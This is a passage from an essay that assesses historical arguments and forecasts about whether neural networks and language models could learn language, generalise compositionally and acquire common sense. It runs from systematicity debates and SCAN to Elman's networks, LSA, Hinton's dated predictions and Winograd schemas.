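The proof by contradiction assumes that an efficient method could always find such a program when one exists. That method could then distinguish data that some short program fits perfectly from data that no short program fits better than chance. Computer scientists have shown that making this distinction is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. If no efficient method exists for that family, as most experts believe, the engineer's method cannot exist either.

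The main published objection, in Michael Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), is that the proof needs the method to work for essentially arbitrary sources of examples. Human behaviour is one particular source with a great deal of regularity, and nobody has shown that it is among the hard ones. Guerzhoy adds that a proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for the biases of actual learning systems. In a close precedent, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in the late 1980s that training even a three-unit network is NP-hard in the worst case, but engineers have since trained vastly larger ones.

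The low bar also makes the result hard to use as a forecast. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 had a perplexity of about 23 on ordinary English, whereas guessing at random from its vocabulary of roughly 50,000 word pieces would give a perplexity of about 50,000. It had therefore learned from examples to predict what people write far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that writing is only part of human behaviour, and that their theorem describes how difficulty grows but does not limit any system of a fixed size. Both answers are correct, but the theorem then doesn't identify any task that a real system will fail at, or any size at which progress should stop.

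## Arguments that neural networks cannot combine known parts in new ways

Compositional generalisation is the ability to understand or produce new combinations of parts one already knows. For example, people who learn the invented verb "to dax" can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice". A neural network might learn many sentences from examples and still be unable to combine their parts in new ways. From the late 1980s, several cognitive scientists argued that the neural networks of their time could not do this, or could not explain how people do it.

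The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known argument in 1988. Their paper, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, criticises the view that cognition arises from networks of simple units that learn by adjusting their connections. Their argument starts from the observation that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They call this property systematicity. Someone who knew English only from a phrase book would lack it, because one can memorise any sentence in the book without learning the others.

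Symbols would explain systematicity. If thoughts are made of symbols, the two thoughts contain the same three parts in a different order, so anyone who has the parts and the pattern "X loves Y" can form both. Some networks of the 1980s had one unit for John as the person who loves and another for John as the person who is loved. Nothing connected these two units, so a network could represent one thought but not the other. A designer could make sure that it represented both, but then the designer's choice, rather than the network, would explain the systematicity.

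### Why the argument allows for success

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network without structured symbols fails to explain systematicity, while one with them merely implements a symbol system, much as transistors do in an ordinary computer. Psychologists would learn nothing new about thought from the second kind. Fodor and Pylyshyn had "no objection at all" to networks as implementations. They pointed out that the VAX, a computer of the period, was also a network of elements that switch on when their input passes a threshold, yet it ran programs that manipulated symbols.

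The second option greatly weakens any forecast that networks will fail. If a network can implement a symbol system, it can do whatever that symbol system can do. A forecaster would also have to assume that training will never produce such an implementation. Fodor and Pylyshyn gave little evidence for that beyond remarking that networks are often an awkward way to build a symbol system.

The closest they came to a forecast was to suggest that networks might be good for drawing statistical inferences. They considered this a modest role because they doubted that much of thinking consists of such inference. They didn't specify a task or date, and we can't judge the suggestion by what language models do, because people still disagree about whether the models' abilities amount to statistical inference.

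### A network that could not copy a 1

The psychologist Gary Marcus (1998) accepted in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* that ordinary networks could represent rules such as "copy the input", but argued that the usual training could not teach them to apply such a rule to every input it covers.

Suppose a network has to learn from these four examples:

| Input | Correct output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
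| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |

Given the input 1111, nearly everyone Marcus asked answered 1111, but his network generally answered 1110. Both answers fit the examples, in which the last digit of the output was always 0.

In a larger experiment, Marcus trained networks to copy strings of ten binary digits. A network trained on all 1,024 strings learned the task easily. Another, trained only on strings ending in 0 (the even numbers), failed to copy the odd ones. Changing the number of hidden units, the number of layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples made no difference.

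The cause lies in the rule that adjusts each weight during training:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activation of the sending unit

With a learning rate of 0.1 and an error signal of 0.2, a weight from an input of 1 changes by 0.02, and a weight from an input of 0 doesn't change. The last digit of an even binary number is always 0, so training on even numbers leaves the weights from that digit's input at their random starting values. The error signal for each output unit also depends only on that unit's own target, so nine output units can learn to copy their inputs without affecting the tenth, which learns to output 0 every time.

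The failure therefore depends on design choices. Marcus's network had a separate unit for each digit, separate weights for each unit, and a training rule that adjusted each weight using only local information. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, describes a network that avoids the problem by holding the whole number in one unit. If that unit passes its value to a single output with a weight of 1, the network copies every number, including those it has never seen. However, this network is too simple to learn arbitrary pairs, such as names and telephone numbers. Critics of his 1998 article suggested another solution, a small network that moves along the string and copies one digit at a time. Marcus agreed that this would work, but he regarded both designs as implementations of symbol manipulation, because they amount to a variable and an instruction to copy it.

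Marcus also predicted that more training of the same kind would not help. A network trained on "a rose is a rose" and similar sentences with 999 different nouns would still fail on the thousandth. Practice on another task did not help either. He taught a network to copy all ten digits and then to reverse strings of even numbers, and it could not reverse strings of odd ones.

This argument still holds for the networks it describes. Extending it to better networks requires assuming that they would share the limitation unless someone built symbols into them. People seem to generalise such patterns very early in life. Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-old babies two minutes of invented sentences with a pattern such as "ga na ga". The babies then paid more attention to new sentences that broke the pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to ones that followed it, such as "wo fe wo". But the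 experiment can't show which kinds of machine could learn to do the same.

### What Marcus predicted in 2001

In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2001) opposed only the most popular kind of neural network, though he complained that audiences always thought he opposed all of them. He argued that successful models of the mind would need relationships between variables, structured representations that can tell "the book on the table" from "the table on the book", and a way to distinguish individuals from kinds, such as Felix from cats in general. He expected that neural networks could provide all three if researchers explored a wider range of designs.

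His evidence included models of the English past tense. Some networks that learned verbs from examples produced odd blends, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail". A 1995 network by Mary Hare, Jeffrey Elman and Kim Daugherty did much better, which they credited to its hidden layer. Marcus and Justin Halberda found that the network performed just as well without the hidden layer, but far worse without a component that received a copy of the verb through built-in connections. Its success therefore depended on something very close to a built-in rule, although its designers had presented it as an alternative to rules.

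Marcus thought symbols explained only part of cognition. He proposed that people form regular past tenses such as "talked" with a rule and retrieve irregular ones such as "sang" from a memory that is sensitive to frequency and similarity, which a network might model well. He gave no dates, and he wrote that he could not rule out alternatives that nobody had yet proposed. As a forecast, the book favours one family of designs over another but leaves open what networks in general will do. Its claims are mainly about how to model people.

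### SCAN

Brenden Lake, of New York University's psychology department, and Marco Baroni, of Facebook's AI laboratory, tested newer networks on the same question in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). They created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. A network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left twice, jump, and walk three times.

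They tried 180 variations of recurrent networks. Everything depended on how they divided the commands between training and testing.

| Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best average score |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80 percent | The other 20 percent | 99.8% |
| All those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" by itself, and commands without it | Longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
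| "Jump" by itself, and commands without it | Longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% |

The networks were very good at new commands that resembled old ones. One trained on only 4 percent of the commands got about 93 percent of the rest right. But when "jump" appeared in training only by itself, the networks could not use it the way they used "walk" and "run". They did well with "turn left" because the action of turning left also appears in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left".

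One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on the simpler "jump right and turn left". Improvement also took more examples than somebody who had worked out the rule would need. When Lake and Baroni added eight longer commands with "jump" to the training set, the score on the remaining ones rose to 38.3 percent, and with 32 it reached 88.4 percent.

The test is somewhat unfair to the networks. A person already knows that jumping is an action like walking, but a network trained on "jump" only in isolation has little evidence that the word works like "walk". Lake and Baroni acknowledged this. A direct reply, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation.

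Lake and Baroni concluded that combining known parts in new ways was "still beyond the grasp" of the best networks. Their claim was about the networks of the time, and it was accurate for the ones they tested. They suggested several remedies, including separate modules for different words, added memory, and training on many tasks governed by similar rules.

### What other training methods achieved

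Researchers soon improved on these scores by changing the networks. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes an experiment by Roberto Dessì and Baroni in which convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones. The convolutional networks' mistakes followed no pattern, however, which suggested that they had not fully learned any of the rules. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports a substantial improvement from a network that handled the arrangement of words separately from their meanings. This improvement gave some support to the view that networks needed more built-in structure.

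In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues took another approach, giving a large language model from OpenAI 14 worked examples that showed how to break a long command into shorter ones and solve those in order. The model then got at least 99 percent of SCAN's commands right, even on the test with longer sequences. When it wrote out its reasoning without first breaking up the command, it scored 16 percent on that test. The model was therefore able to solve these commands, but did not do so reliably without examples of how to break them up.

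In 2023 Lake and Baroni tried one of the remedies they had suggested, meta-learning, or learning to learn. As Millière describes the study, they trained a standard transformer on a stream of artificial tasks, each with its own hidden grammar for turning instructions into outputs. The network had to infer how the words of a new task worked from a few examples and then interpret new combinations of them. Because the rules kept changing, memorising the answers to earlier tasks was not enough. On new tasks, the network was about as accurate as people and made similar kinds of errors. It also achieved some of the best scores of the time on standard tests of combining known parts in new ways, without any built-in rules for combining words.

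The result is good evidence that a network can acquire the ability through training, but it does not show that ordinary training produces it, because Lake and Baroni designed the tasks to teach it. However, Shikhar Murty and colleagues found that longer ordinary training may sometimes be enough. Their networks became significantly better at new sentences that required structural rules when training continued well after the networks had mastered their examples.

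### Where large models still fail

A language model may answer two questions correctly but fail a question that combines them. For example, it may correctly name a book's author and give that author's year of birth, yet get the year wrong when asked directly when the book's author was born. The "compositionality gap" is the share of cases in which a model gets both steps right separately but the combined question wrong. Ofir Press and colleagues found this gap in GPT-3 in 2022, and *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) also measures it.

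The gap persisted in newer models, including versions of Llama 3 and OLMo 2. One task was to add 100 to a number and double the result, and another was to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word. The models had to answer after seeing a few examples that showed only inputs and final outputs. A person asked to answer instantly might also stumble. The gap is therefore strong evidence that models are unreliable when they answer quickly, but weaker evidence about models that can write out the first step before taking the second.

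More recent work treats the weakness as something training can reduce. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes compositional generalisation in language models as limited, citing failures on puzzles and on questions that require several pieces of knowledge. It proposes teaching models to combine what they already know while they train by reinforcement learning, with a program rewarding correct answers. Lifan Yuan and colleagues reported in 2026 that models can learn new skills in this kind of training by combining old ones.

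### Whether networks form symbols inside

If large networks succeed because they have developed symbols, Fodor and Pylyshyn's second option describes them well. Millière finds that the evidence only partly supports this. A symbol system keeps a variable separate from its value, so "the person who loves" can be John or Mary without any change to the rule. Researchers have found mechanisms inside trained transformers that do something similar, but Millière calls this variable binding "fuzzy" because the way a network stores a role can depend somewhat on what fills it.

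One such mechanism is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever came after it. Given "a blicket is a", it would match the last "a" to the first and predict "blicket", completing the sentence that Marcus's network could not. The transformer has two advantages over that network. It represents an unfamiliar word using pieces that appeared in its training data, so "blicket" does not need a new, untrained unit. It also uses the same weights at every position in the text, so what it learns at one position can carry over to another.

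Marcus might reasonably answer that shared weights and a copying mechanism are the kind of thing he said a network needed. He said much the same in 1998 about the small network that moves along a string. But he also argued that the machinery for manipulating symbols must exist before learning begins. The designers of transformers built in a general way of passing information between positions, and the networks developed induction heads during training. Marcus did not specify how much of the mechanism must be built in precisely enough to settle whether this confirms his claim.

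Human thought may not be purely symbolic either. Millière reports that both people and language models reason more accurately when a problem's content is familiar and plausible, although rules of logic should apply equally to any content. Some connectionists had replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn that human thinking is less systematic than the two supposed, and these results give that reply some support.

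### Cannot, cannot without help, or cannot without symbols

The claim that neural networks cannot combine known parts in new ways is false. Lake and Baroni's 2023 network did so in a controlled test, and an agent that completes a week-long software task has to combine familiar commands in ways nobody has before. But the leading critics had not made a claim this strong. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed for networks that implement symbols, and Marcus wanted people to build them.

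A weaker claim is that networks need special training or very large scale to do this well. This has mostly been right. The recurrent networks of 2017 failed, and the later successes came from meta-learning, longer training, different designs or much larger models. The claim is also easy to defend, because almost any successful method can count as special. Scale may help partly by leaving fewer gaps in the training data. An enormous body of text contains most words in many combinations, so a model trained on it seldom encounters anything like the "jump" test.

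The most practically important claim is that networks will need symbolic tools to become reliable. Not every compositional task requires them, since the 2023 network had no such tools. The claim is harder to judge for more demanding work, because many language agents can run code, and programming languages and the software that executes them are symbol systems in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) extends the question to the harness, the program that surrounds a model and manages its work.

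Whether code execution supports the hybrid claim depends on which part of the system does the combining. When a model sends a long multiplication to a calculator, the calculator applies the rules of arithmetic, which gives the hybrid claim some support. But when a model writes a new program and runs it, the network has already combined the commands, and running the program mainly shows whether it combined them correctly. Comparing models with people is especially difficult in software work, because human programmers also run their code.

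The same issue arises with proof checkers, which are programs that test whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. A checker can reject a bad proof, but a person or another program has to find a good one. When a language model finds the proof, the new combination of ideas comes from the network, while the checker makes the result certain. The checker contributes more if it sends back errors for the model to fix, since the model might never have reached a correct proof without it.

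The hybrid claim has therefore held up well as a forecast that useful systems would combine networks with symbolic programs, but poorly as a forecast that networks would be unable to combine ideas until engineers built symbols into them. Marcus had mainly argued for symbolic machinery inside the network, whereas agents' tools are ordinary programs outside it. To find out how much these tools add, researchers would have to test the same model on the same unfamiliar problems with and without the tools, allowing it equal time to work out the steps in writing.

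## The researchers who expected learning networks to succeed

Many of the people who expected neural networks to learn language were also cognitive scientists. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland, with Geoffrey Hinton and other colleagues, published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume collection that revived connectionism. They argued that the mind stores knowledge in the connections between simple units. Rogers and McClelland recall that the collection challenged the dominant view of thinking as symbol processing. That same year Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, the error calculation developers still use to train language models.

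The collection's claims were mainly about people. They imply a forecast about machines only if we assume that an artificial network with enough of the right experience could learn what people learn. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland compared language to a honeycomb. A simple rule describes the honeycomb's shape, but the shape comes from balls of wax pressing against each other, and the rule isn't stated anywhere in the wax. They thought the rules of grammar might similarly describe what speakers do without being stored in speakers' heads.

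### A network that learned the past tense

Children learning English often say "went" at first, later start saying "goed", and eventually return to "went". Many psychologists took "goed" as evidence that the child had learned a rule, since adults don't say it. Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to show that a network without rules would make the same mistake.

They broke each verb into overlapping groups of three sounds, so that "came" became start–k–long a, k–long a–m, and long a–m–end. They then described each group by features, such as a vowel between two consonants that briefly stop the breath. The network had 460 input units for the features of the verb and 460 output units for those of its past tense. Every input was connected directly to every output, with no hidden layer, for a total of 211,600 adjustable connections. When an output unit was off but should have been on, the training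 procedure added 1 to the weight of its connection from each active input. When the unit was on but should have been off, the procedure subtracted 1.

Rumelhart and McClelland used a much smaller network to show why this produces errors like "goed". Each input was a set of three numbers, one from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule was to keep the first two numbers and swap 7 and 8, so 2-5-8 became 2-5-7. The one exception was 1-4-7, which stayed the same. After 20 rounds of training on these two examples, the network set each output unit correctly almost 90 percent of the time. They then trained it on all 18 possible sets. After ten rounds it applied the rule to the exception too, because the other 17 examples had strengthened the connections that produced the swap. After 500 rounds it got nearly everything right, including the exception.

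Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the full network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through the list ten times. They then added 410 less common verbs, which cut the share of irregular verbs from 80 percent to 20 percent, and went through all 420 another 190 times. For roughly the first 20 of those passes, the network favoured forms like "gived" over irregular forms it had already learned. By the end, it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

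They also tested it on 86 verbs that were not in its training data. It correctly produced "wept" and "clung", but it also produced "catched" and "digged", as a child might. The table shows its output for the 72 regular verbs of the 86, counting only forms above a minimum strength.

| Forms the network produced | Verbs |
|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 |
| The correct form and at least one wrong form | 12 |
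| Only wrong forms | 6 |
| None | 6 |

Rumelhart and McClelland emphasised that the correct past tense was among the network's answers for 60 of the 66 verbs it answered. In *On Language and Connectionism*, Pinker and Prince counted 24 failures out of 72 verbs (33 percent) in the same results, and judged 20 of them serious. They pointed out that no adult is stumped by the past tense of "soak" or says "toureder" for "toured".

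### What the critics got right

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published their critique in 1988. They admired the network for making precise predictions, which they said was almost unheard of in research on how children learn language. They also found faults that its inventors had missed or played down.

Because the network received only the sound of a verb, it could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses. It could also learn rules that exist in no human language. It had no general representation of a verb stem to which speakers can add "-ed", so it could fail to produce a past tense for a verb with an unfamiliar combination of sounds.

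Their objection about children was just as serious. The network started making errors like "gived" when Rumelhart and McClelland suddenly added many regular verbs to its training, and Pinker and Prince argued that children's vocabularies don't change that way. Rumelhart and McClelland had admitted that their training schedule exaggerated the change. Pinker and Prince also sketched a system of competing rules that grow stronger with use, and showed that it too could go through a stage of producing errors like "speaked", so childlike errors couldn't settle whether children use rules.

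Pinker and Prince went further than their evidence allowed when they wrote that many of the faults were impossible to fix, or fixable only by copying the symbolic theory. Some of the faults were specific to the network they examined. A language model can usually tell "ring" from "wring" by the rest of the sentence, although Pinker and Prince could answer that their theory already represented words separately from their sounds.

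Later networks did much better at producing past tenses. In the early 1990s, a program that learned symbolic rules easily beat the existing networks on unseen verbs, but a better network then beat the program. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a modern recurrent network that was nearly perfect on new regular verbs. A year later, Maria Corkery and colleagues found that networks of this type did not reliably match people's judgements about invented verbs, so the dispute about human minds continued.

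McClelland and Patterson defended the connectionist side by pointing out that children learn the regular past tense gradually, and that a verb's sound and meaning influence how people inflect it. They argued that networks, unlike a uniform rule, predict both. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut thought it unclear who had won, but found that many language researchers had adopted the network's central ideas.

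### Predicting the next word in 1990

Training the past-tense network required supplying the right answer for every verb. In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist in San Diego, trained a network to predict the next word, a task whose answers are already in the text.

A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs. Elman represented each word by a string of 31 digits, a single 1 and the rest 0s, so nothing in the strings indicated that "cat" was more like "dog" than like "smash". The network had 150 hidden units. At each step it also received a copy of these units' previous state, which gave it a memory of earlier words. It went through the 27,354 words six times.

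Nobody could predict the exact next word, because many verbs can follow "woman". Elman therefore compared the network's output with how often each word came next in the same context. On a scale where 1 means identical proportions, the average match was 0.916.

He then examined the states of the hidden units. The states for nouns resembled each other, as did those for verbs. Among the nouns, living things formed one group and objects another, with smaller groups for people, animals, food and breakable things. When he replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran the network without further training, the state for "zog" was grouped with the words for people, where "man" had been.

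One colleague warned that averaging a word's states over many sentences could create such groups even if the network had learned nothing. Elman repeated the analysis with every individual state and found the same groups. A more lasting limitation is that the sentence generator had used categories like these, so the network was recovering a built-in structure much tidier than that of real English. In related work, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, found that a network of this design could learn a small artificial grammar perfectly.

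Elman trained his network to predict, as developers later did with language models, but he did not forecast that prediction would be enough to produce a capable machine. He called his results preliminary, and he wrote about a related experiment that prediction is not a language learner's main goal. He also noted that the network had no information about the world the words referred to. McClelland joked that this was like trying to learn a language by listening to the radio. Language models later learned a great deal largely from text.

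### Babies and word boundaries

In another experiment, Elman removed the spaces from 200 sentences and trained a network to predict the next letter. Its errors jumped at the start of each word and fell as the word went on, so they gave a rough guide to where words began. Babies face a similar problem, because speakers rarely pause between words.

Aslin and Saffran (2025) recall that researchers had long assumed that babies pick up much of their first language by mere exposure, but did not know what patterns babies could detect. Saffran, Aslin and Newport, in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants* (1996), tested this with invented words such as "bidaku", "padoti" and "golabu". A speech synthesiser repeated four three-syllable words in random order for two minutes, 180 words in all, with no pauses or changes of stress. The only clue was the transitional probability between syllables:

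probability of Y after X = frequency of XY ÷ frequency of X

The probability that one syllable would follow another was 1 inside a word, because "da" always followed "bi", and about 0.33 across a word boundary, because any of the other three words could come next.

The researchers then played single strings of syllables and measured how long each baby looked towards the sound. In the first experiment, 24 babies listened to the words for 7.97 seconds on average and to scrambled syllables for 8.85 seconds, so they evidently noticed that the scrambled strings were new. In the second, another 24 babies listened to words for 6.77 seconds and to strings that crossed a word boundary for 7.60 seconds. These strings had occurred during the two minutes, but less often than the words, so the babies might have been tracking how common whole strings were. In a 1998 study, the same researchers made the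 words and the boundary-crossing strings equally common and again found that babies could tell them apart.

Bates and Elman, in a commentary published with the 1996 study by Saffran and colleagues, took it as proof that babies can learn from simple statistics. The study is strong evidence of that, but finding word boundaries is a long way from learning grammar. Saffran and colleagues did not know whether the ability was specific to language, and suggested that babies might have inborn biases in how they learn. They made no forecast about machines, but their results gave forecasters less reason to accept a premise behind some nativist arguments, that young children are poor learners.

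### Word meanings from an encyclopedia

A year later, Landauer and Dumais asked how children learn seven to ten new words a day when nobody explains most of them. In *A Solution to Plato's Problem* (1997), they proposed that much of a word's meaning can be learned from the contexts it appears in. Their method, latent semantic analysis (LSA), starts with a table that counts how often each word appears in each passage. It then compresses the table so that each word becomes a point in a space with a few hundred dimensions, where words with similar meanings are close together.

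They explained the value of compression with an example of three houses. An observer on a hilltop estimates that house A is 5 units from both B and C, and that B and C are 8 units apart. If the houses are on a straight road with A in the middle, the distance from B to C must equal the sum of the other two, so at least one estimate is wrong. Changing the estimates to 4.5, 4.5 and 9 makes them consistent by using each one to correct the others. Similarly, "gears" and "brakes" may seldom appear in the same passage, but both appear with "cars", and fitting all the words into a space with a limited number of dimensions brings the two closer together.

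Landauer and Dumais ran latent semantic analysis (LSA) on about 4.6 million words from an encyclopedia and tested it on 80 synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language. In an example from ACL's *TOEFL Synonym Questions (State of the art)*, the task is to choose the word closest in meaning to "levied" from "imposed", "believed", "requested" and "correlated". LSA scored 64.4 percent, and applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5 percent. Random guessing would average 25 percent.

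The near tie slightly overstates LSA's performance, because the researchers tried different numbers of dimensions to see which worked best. LSA also ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". But it learned a good deal about vocabulary from text alone, without grammar, sensory input or hand-coded knowledge. A simpler program that counted how often words occurred together on web pages later got 59 of the 80 questions right, or 74 percent.

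### What they did not foresee

These researchers were right that prediction and co-occurrence carry a surprising amount of information about language, but their experiments were tiny by later standards. The table compares the amounts of language used.

| Learner | Amount of language |
|---|---|
| Babies in the 1996 study | 180 spoken words |
| Past-tense network | 420 verbs, most of them repeated 190 times |
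| Elman's network | 27,354 words, repeated six times |
| LSA | About 4.6 million words |
| English-speaking child by age 12 | At most 100 million words |
| Llama 3, a language model | Up to 15 trillion words |

The last two figures, which differ by a factor of 150,000, come from Oh and Linzen's *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*. Landauer and Dumais came closest to anticipating the importance of scale. They argued that weak clues in language combine to give strong results only in very large samples, so experiments with miniature languages could miss the effect. But they had in mind the amount of language a person encounters, not thousands of times more. Millière attributes the later success of neural networks to internet-sized datasets, greater computing power, better training techniques and new designs.

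The most important of these designs for language, the transformer, handles memory in a way a psychologist would have had little reason to suggest. Elman's network had to fit its whole memory into 150 numbers, and information about earlier words tended to fade, much as it does for people. A transformer keeps a representation of every word in a long text and can use any of them at each step.

Connectionists had also hoped that better networks would behave more like people. For a while, models that predicted text more accurately also gave better estimates of how long people spend reading each word. Oh and Linzen report that this relationship reversed in studies from about 2022 onward, because the newest models predict words much better than people can. For example, a model may predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in", while many readers could not. The bridging assumption helped researchers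 choose how to train machines, but the most capable machines no longer make humanlike predictions.

### Hinton's dated forecasts

Rumelhart and McClelland ended their 1986 chapter by saying they suspected similar ideas would prove useful for other aspects of language learning. They were broadly right, but they gave no date, and neither they nor Elman said when a network would be able to hold a conversation. Hinton gave several dates after deep learning had begun to succeed.

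| Date | Hinton's forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | He would be disappointed if no program could watch a YouTube video and tell a story about it within five years | Partly right: programs could describe short clips by 2019, but not reliably |
| May 2015 | Computers would have common sense within a decade | Too vague to score without an agreed test |
| November 2015 | Human-level AI would come no sooner than 2070 | Still open, but he abandoned it in 2023 |
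| November 2016 | Deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Wrong about the need for radiologists |
| May 2023 | AI would surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years | Still open |

In the best-known remark, Hinton said in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists immediately. Five years later, hospitals still depended on them. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

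That defence works better for the claim about image analysis than for the advice about training. Radiologists also choose which scans to do, discuss results with doctors and patients, and carry out procedures. Hinton knew a great deal about what networks could learn to recognise in images, but his advice also depended on an assumption about radiologists' work that somebody who had worked in a radiology department could have corrected.

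He later judged that his forecasts about general intelligence had erred in the opposite direction. In 2023 he said he had previously thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. He had defended neural networks for decades and was still surprised by how quickly they improved.

### Why they were right

The connectionists may have done better because they believed that much of human knowledge is graded and statistical, and that a general learning procedure can acquire it. The studies of babies and of vocabulary supported this belief, but not until a decade after the connectionists had committed to it. General expertise about minds can't explain their advantage, since their opponents had it too. Pinker and Prince knew at least as much about English verbs as Rumelhart and McClelland did.

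Practical experience is a more promising explanation. Rumelhart, McClelland and Elman built networks and watched them find patterns that nobody had programmed. So did the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who with Charles Rosenberg presented NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, in 1987. But sceptics trained networks too. Marcus's networks could not copy a 1, and Linzen and colleagues concluded from theirs that predicting text did not teach enough grammar. Experience showed researchers what the networks of the day could do, but they still had to judge which failures a better design or more data would fix.

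These researchers also helped bring about the outcome they expected, which an outside forecaster could not have done. Hinton helped to popularise backpropagation in 1986, and in 2012 he and two of his students produced AlexNet, the image classifier that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning. The group's success is therefore partly evidence of persistence and engineering skill.

People are also more likely to remember the researchers who turned out to be right. Long before 1986, Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist who built an early learning network called the perceptron, expected networks to succeed. In July 1958 The New York Times reported a prediction that later perceptrons would recognise people and instantly translate speech. Machines eventually did both, but after decades of work and with very different networks. According to Millière, connectionist research produced only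 modest results for much of its history, and its networks often did worse than symbolic programs.

Even Hinton backed ideas that did not succeed. In September 2017 he told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation and that researchers should throw it all away and start again. Google researchers had introduced the transformer three months earlier, and the language models that followed still relied on backpropagation. Later that year Hinton and two colleagues published a new network design, capsule networks, which never displaced standard designs. His judgement looks better than it was if people remember only his faith in neural networks.

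A fair test would need a list of everyone who had a view in 1986, including those who backed learning methods that people have since forgotten, and nobody kept one. The year of the test would also matter, because in 2000 neither neural networks nor programs built from hand-written rules could hold a sensible conversation on any topic.

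## Lists of abilities that language models were said to lack

By 2020 language models could write fluent paragraphs, so sceptics turned from grammar to listing other abilities that people need in order to use language, such as common sense and an understanding of other people's beliefs. They made much the same argument about each ability, which was that people use it for a certain task, predicting text doesn't give it to a model, and so models will fail the task.

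This reasoning assumes that nothing can do the task without X and that training on text cannot produce X. If a model does the task, at least one of these assumptions is false, but its success doesn't show whether the model acquired X or did the task without it. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to forecast what machines can do, provided the model keeps succeeding when the task changes.

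### Meaning and the octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers living alone on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers, and it handles small talk well. Then the other speaker, armed only with sticks, meets an angry bear and asks for help. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would have nothing useful to say, because it could not know what "bear" and "stick" refer to.

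They tried a similar message on GPT-2, which gave no sensible advice. It also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that any model trained purely on text would fail too. That forecast could be tested, and it was already wrong when they presented the paper in July. GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in May, was trained on text alone. Given a few examples, it added two-digit numbers correctly every time in OpenAI's test and three-digit numbers 80 percent of the time.

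Any leading chatbot in 2026 can also suggest what to do about a bear. The octopus was a misleading comparison partly because it overheard only two people, while a model's training text describes bears and sticks in many different contexts. Another part of the argument doesn't depend on how well a model performs any task. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, give the example of a tickle, a word that a model can use without having felt the sensation. Models may well lack the sensation, but a forecaster can't use that to predict what they will get wrong.

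### Common sense and Winograd schemas

In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense named after the AI researcher Terry Winograd. The machine has to work out what a word such as "it" refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", it means the suitcase. Grammar doesn't show which is meant, and Levesque tried to choose sentences that a program couldn't solve by looking up which words usually occur together. He thought a machine that answered such questions correctly would very probably be thinking.

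The best program at a 2016 contest scored 58 percent. The table shows later scores on a standard set of 273 questions, on which guessing would score 50 percent and people score above 90 percent.

| Year | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Language models trained by Trinh and Le | 64% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 71% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, after practice on thousands of similar questions | 90% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no practice | 88% |

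The test no longer distinguishes the best models from people. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, two of the best-known sceptics, accepted this in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, written with three colleagues, but they did not accept that the winning systems had common sense. Either Levesque's questions were easier to answer without common sense than he expected, or common sense was easier to learn from text, and the scores don't show which.

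### Other people's beliefs

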